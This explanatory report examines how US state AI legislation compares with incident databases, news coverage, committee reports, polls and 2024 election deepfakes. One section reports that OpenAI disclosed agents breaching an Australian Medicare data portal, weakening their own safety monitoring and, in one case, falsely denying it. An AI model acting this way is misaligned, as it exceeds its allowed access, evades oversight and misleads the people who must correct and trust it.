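Legislators in states without an AI law were more likely to respond. A popular account may influence these legislators most, since they have not yet had to learn how the systems work. But the story about Williams was true, and the experiment does not show whether a false one would have been as effective. Schiff and Schiff also measured only interest in AI, not whether the offices that attended the webinar gave less time to other issues.

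## Counts of laws, incidents and news coverage

Deliberate misuse of AI, such as scams and fake videos, is the largest category of recorded incidents, and American states have introduced many bills about it. This rough match is weak evidence that legislators respond to actual harm, because incident databases draw mainly on the news and legislators follow the news too. Election deepfakes are a better test, because journalists and researchers looked hard for them in 2024. They found few that mattered, yet about 20 states had passed laws against them by that November.

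### State committees, researchers and the public

Many American states set up committees to study AI before they legislate. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, compared the 18 reports that such committees had published with research on human-computer interaction and related fields. For the research side they used the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that sorts more than 700 risks from 65 documents into 24 categories. One researcher matched the risks in the state reports to the same categories. These are some of the results:

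| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Worse performance for some groups | 17% | 50% |

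Science fiction evidently did not set these committees' agenda. They wrote about bias and secrecy, and ignored machines with goals of their own.

The comparison is a little unfair to the committees, because the research documents exist to list risks and so mention more of them than a short report does. With 24 categories and a lenient statistical threshold, some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance, but the zero in the first row is not. If each committee had been as likely as a research document to mention that risk, the chance of all 18 leaving it out would be 0.52¹⁸, or less than one in 100,000.

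How often researchers mention a danger also doesn't measure how much harm it does. The study is better evidence about whom the committees listened to. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from industry and three from civic groups. Overall, the 18 reports also covered benefits more thoroughly than risks. This fits the explanation that interest groups shape what officials attend to more than mistaken beliefs do.

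In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) compared government policy with what the public wants. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave control to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because the features varied at random, the researchers could measure the effect of each.

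People chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. The preferences for government control and for international rules were about a quarter as strong. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which emphasizes innovation and self-regulation, fits public preferences worst, even among Americans.

That conclusion rests on a broad description of each country's approach, not on a count of its laws, and it describes the US federal government better than the state governments. Legislators also can't tell from a general wish for safety whether to start with welfare software or with weapons.

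### Bills and laws by subject

Counts of new state AI laws for 2025 differ. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) gives roughly 100, MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* gives 145, and *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) gives 159. The sources define "AI law" differently. MultiState, for example, includes laws on driverless cars, facial recognition and funding for AI education.

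Jamison and Palacios Figueroa report on a student-led project at the University of Florida that sorted more than 1,000 bills from 2025 by subject. Twenty percent dealt with how state agencies buy, use and oversee AI. Another 113 concerned consumer protection, and 91 concerned transparency and labels. The other two subjects in the top five were child safety and biometrics, a category that included deepfakes.

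Neither social scoring nor crime forecasting is on this list, although some bills on government use may cover police software. State legislators therefore seem to have spent little time on the popular accounts of Chinese social credit and predictive policing. The largest category covers the kind of software at issue in the welfare inquiries, which few members of the public have heard of.

Introducing a bill takes little effort, however. By MultiState's count, only 145 of 1,208 bills became law in 2025, or about one in eight. New York legislators introduced 30 bills on government use and passed few of them. Bill counts therefore overstate the attention a subject gets, but failed bills also take up hearings and staff time, which a count of laws leaves out.

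The subjects also change quickly. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, including 14 on companion chatbots and at least six on health insurers' use of AI. Brennen also counted more than 100 chatbot bills, while the Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank, had counted 22 in March. Legislators introduced more bills after March, but the size of the gap suggests that the two sources also used different definitions.

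Federal policy, as well as harm, may explain the shift towards children and consumers. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge burdensome state AI laws, but listed child safety and data centres among the subjects that Washington should leave to the states. Legislators who wanted to avoid a federal challenge had good reason to choose those subjects. Lobbyists complain about the overall volume of state legislation. In *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, a press release from a technology trade group, Jones (2026) says that nearly every state in session introduced AI bills and warns of a patchwork of requirements.

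California's "No Robo Bosses Act", which the legislature passed in 2026, only partly follows the popular picture of a machine that decides alone. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) explains that the bill would forbid employers to discipline or fire anyone by relying solely on software. But the bill also covers employers who rely primarily on software, and would require a person to corroborate the result. A count of bills by subject would record this as one employment bill, without showing that its scope is wider than the popular picture.

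### What the news covers

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out 12,385 articles that described harm from AI and to sort the harms into the MIT catalogue's seven broad domains. They checked samples by hand and found that GPT-4o did this well.

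Economic, social and environmental harms appeared in 25 to 45 percent of articles, depending on the country, and malicious use in 31 to 39 percent. Human-computer interaction, which includes relying too much on AI and using it unsafely, was the least covered domain, at 9 percent. Companion chatbots belong to this domain, and they were the most active subject of state AI legislation in 2026, so news coverage up to 2024 would have been a poor guide to what legislators did.

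Broad categories can also include opposite complaints, so two legislators could both cite coverage of "AI bias" and want incompatible laws. In right-leaning American outlets, 36 percent of articles covered discrimination and toxic content, compared with 25 percent in left-leaning ones. The right-leaning outlets complained, for instance, that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, while the left-leaning ones wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour.

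The researchers could retrieve only 17.5 percent of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls. They also gave every article the same weight, regardless of how many people read it.

### Why incidents follow the news

Several public databases collect reports of harm from AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads "directly or indirectly" to harm to health, rights, property, infrastructure or the environment. Other databases also include near misses (*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

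*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three databases into a set of 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026 and used a language model to sort them into the MIT categories. Malicious use accounted for 43 percent of the incidents, and failures of the AI systems themselves accounted for 13 percent. Malicious use also received more news coverage than system failures in all six countries that Allaham and colleagues studied.

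The percentages depend heavily on the choice of sample. To find out whether companies had warned investors about the risks behind these incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to companies that file reports with the American financial regulator. In that group, malicious use fell to 8 percent and system failures rose to 30 percent, largely because scammers don't file such reports. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) started with 1,123 incidents and kept 480 after removing scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other cases that did not suit its question.

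Even an agreed list would not measure harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things, which multiply together:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose people use a program ten million times a year and it harms someone once in every 100,000 uses, or 100 times a year. If the press reports a tenth of these harms, the database gains ten incidents. If reporters then become more interested and cover three-tenths, the database gains 30, although the number of harms hasn't changed.

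The share of incidents that gets recorded also differs by type of harm. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the press favours surprising or controversial events, and that a few prolific volunteers submit many of the reports in the AI Incident Database, almost all in English. One volunteer described running out of time to look for more articles on an incident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says reports may decline as a technology becomes routine. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its method favours "acute, legally visible, and socially alarming events". Such counts are less likely to include gradual, less visible harm, such as a benefits office underpaying thousands of people by a few pounds a week.

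Incident counts also leave out the size of each incident. Allmendinger and colleagues count an ongoing episode once, however many people it affects. By that rule, a scheme like Robodebt, which took money from about 381,000 people, would count the same as a single fake video. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. But a few of the 2025 entries described whole groups of users, so the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025.

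A match between laws and recorded incidents may therefore prove little, because both can follow news coverage. If two harms are equally common and equally bad, but reporters write ten stories about the first and one about the second, the database could list ten incidents of the first and one of the second. Legislators who read the same newspapers could introduce bills in the same proportion. Their priorities would then match the recorded incidents, but the second harm would get only a tenth as much attention as the first.

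### The agents that OpenAI reported

The public learns of some harms only because a company discloses them. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government did not hear of it until September.

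In two other cases, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

Older rules fit such agents badly. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, explain that regulators designed audits and impact assessments for systems with one defined task, such as ranking loan applicants, where an auditor can compare the output with known results. A general-purpose model has no single task to test. None of the American cases resembles a case of biased scoring, and an audit of selection rates would have found nothing wrong.

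Some people foresaw the problem. Nearly half of the research documents in the MIT catalogue mention AI that pursues its own goals, though OpenAI's cases do not establish that its agents had goals of their own. All 18 state committees left the subject out, but California and New York then passed laws in 2025 that require the largest developers to report dangerous incidents, including loss of control, to officials. Neither law requires the reports to be public.

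The 19 cases can't show that OpenAI's agents behave worse than its competitors' agents, because a company that publishes its failures will look worse in a database than one that doesn't. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies they studied had themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents involving them.

### Election deepfakes in 2024

Election deepfakes are AI-generated fake images, audio or video of candidates and officials. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI. That month, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary.

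The Alan Turing Institute's *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024) identified 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. It found no evidence that these cases had measurably changed a result. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation fact-checkers rated on its platforms during the major elections of 2024.

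In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan examined uses of AI in elections that the magazine *Wired* had collected from around the world. In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody had meant to deceive anyone. Venezuelan journalists, for example, had used artificial newsreaders to protect themselves from the government. Most of the deceptive content would have been cheap to produce without AI, by editing a video or hiring an impersonator.

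These low counts are more persuasive than most incident figures. Reporters and researchers searched for election deepfakes all year, so any distortion from that attention should have made the counts too high. However, the counts omit fakes that circulated only in private messages, and they count every fake equally, though one well-timed recording could matter more than a hundred that nobody believed. They also leave out a different harm, in which politicians dismiss real evidence as fake, as Donald Trump did in August 2024 when he falsely claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally.

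Five US states had laws on election deepfakes at the end of 2023, about 20 by the November 2024 election, and 28 by the end of 2025. Most of these laws require a label or forbid deceptive fakes in the weeks before a vote. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of California's laws, one of them for violating free speech.

The warnings may have kept fakes rare by leading companies to tighten their rules, making voters suspicious, and prompting laws that deterred people from making fakes. There is some evidence that company rules helped. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the election. The laws are a less likely explanation, because Britain had no law specifically against election deepfakes and researchers found few there too. The effect of the warnings can't be ruled out, since nobody can observe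 2024 without them, but supporters of this explanation would need to show that fakes were more common where companies and governments did less.

The low counts are also a poor forecast, because AI video has improved greatly since 2024 and campaigns have become more willing to use it. In October 2025, Republican Senate campaigners released a fake video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer saying a line from a real interview that a news outlet had published only as text. The same month, a fake news report showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from Ireland's presidential election days before the vote, which she won. These two cases show that the threat was real, but not how common it has become.

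Whether the laws were misdirected depends on what they displaced. Most were short and similar to one another, so they probably took little time to draft. Legislators have also targeted deepfakes with clearer victims. The Free State Foundation counted 188 deepfake bills in 38 states by March 2026. Such bills commonly deal with sexual images or fraud, so treating all 188 as a response to election fears would exaggerate the error.

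### Water, electricity and data centres

Many people have heard that each question to a chatbot uses a bottle of water. The claim comes from a September 2024 estimate by the *Washington Post* and researchers at the University of California, Riverside, that writing a 100-word email with GPT-4 used 519 millilitres. In August 2025 Google published measurements for its chatbot, Gemini, in which the median text question used 0.26 millilitres of water and 0.24 watt-hours of electricity.

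The gap arises partly because Google counted the water that cools its data centres, while the earlier estimate also included the water that power stations use. If power stations use roughly four litres per kilowatt-hour, a plausible American average, the electricity for one Gemini question would add about one millilitre. The total would still be about one four-hundredth of the bottle.

Someone who asked ten such questions a day would use 0.24 × 10 × 365 = 876 watt-hours of electricity in a year, less than an average American home uses in an hour. The 0.24 figure is Google's own and describes a typical text question. Making a video or running an agent for several hours uses far more.

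Data centres may still strain the places where companies build them, because a tiny amount per question can become a large local demand when millions of people's questions go to one site. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an American government research centre, estimated that data centres used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023 and could use 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. The independent monitor of PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, DC, attributed to data centres $9.3 billion of one year's costs for securing enough generating capacity, which customers pay through their bills.

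Voters seem to have understood this reasonably well. *Views of AI and data centers* (Cousens, Smith and Russell, 2025), a December 2025 poll of 1,000 registered voters, found that most had heard little or nothing about new data centres, but their greatest concern was that data centres would use too much energy and raise local bills. They were roughly evenly split on having one nearby, with 36 percent in favour and 32 percent against.

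State laws reflected the same concern. By Brennen's count, legislatures had passed 28 data-centre laws in 2026 by July. Oklahoma required electricity companies to set special rates so that very large customers cover the costs they cause. Alabama gave its utility regulator a process for reviewing large power contracts, Idaho restricted where data centres can buy cooling water, and Washington ended a tax exemption for replacement equipment. Maine's legislature voted for a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it.

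These laws deal with the right problem, and the case for them doesn't depend on the popular but false figure about the bottle of water. The figure may have helped to get people interested, but a legislator who believed it would more likely have written a limit on chatbot use than a new electricity rate.

### Extinction warnings and present harms

Experiments have found little sign that extinction warnings distract the public from other dangers of AI, but institutions could behave differently. The best early test is 2023. Extinction warnings became major news that spring, and critics said they would draw attention away from bias, surveillance and job losses.

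Policy that year does not support the critics' account. President Biden's executive order in October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, deepfakes, transparency and electoral interference. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November fits the account better. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects linked to catastrophe, and only one with democracy, civil rights and equality. The organisers replied that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle present harms.

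Funding for work on AI's present harms also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation awarded $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In August 2023 it awarded the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" also rose after the spring. A statistical model of searches since January 2022 links greater interest in existential risk to somewhat less interest in copyright, but shows no clear effect on most other subjects. These searches are weak evidence, because ChatGPT had increased interest in all AI topics, and interest in bias might have risen faster without the extinction warnings. The grants are also an early sign at best, since foundations can take months to decide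 and may have chosen some recipients before the warnings spread.

Later state laws look more like what the critics predicted. Dozens of broad bills against algorithmic discrimination failed in 2025, and Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of such protection in 2026. Brennen and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the Trump administration's hostility to diversity programmes, which made discrimination a risky subject for a bill. But legislators turned to children, consumers and electricity costs rather than to fears of catastrophe. Only California, New York and Illinois have passed broad safety laws for the most advanced models.
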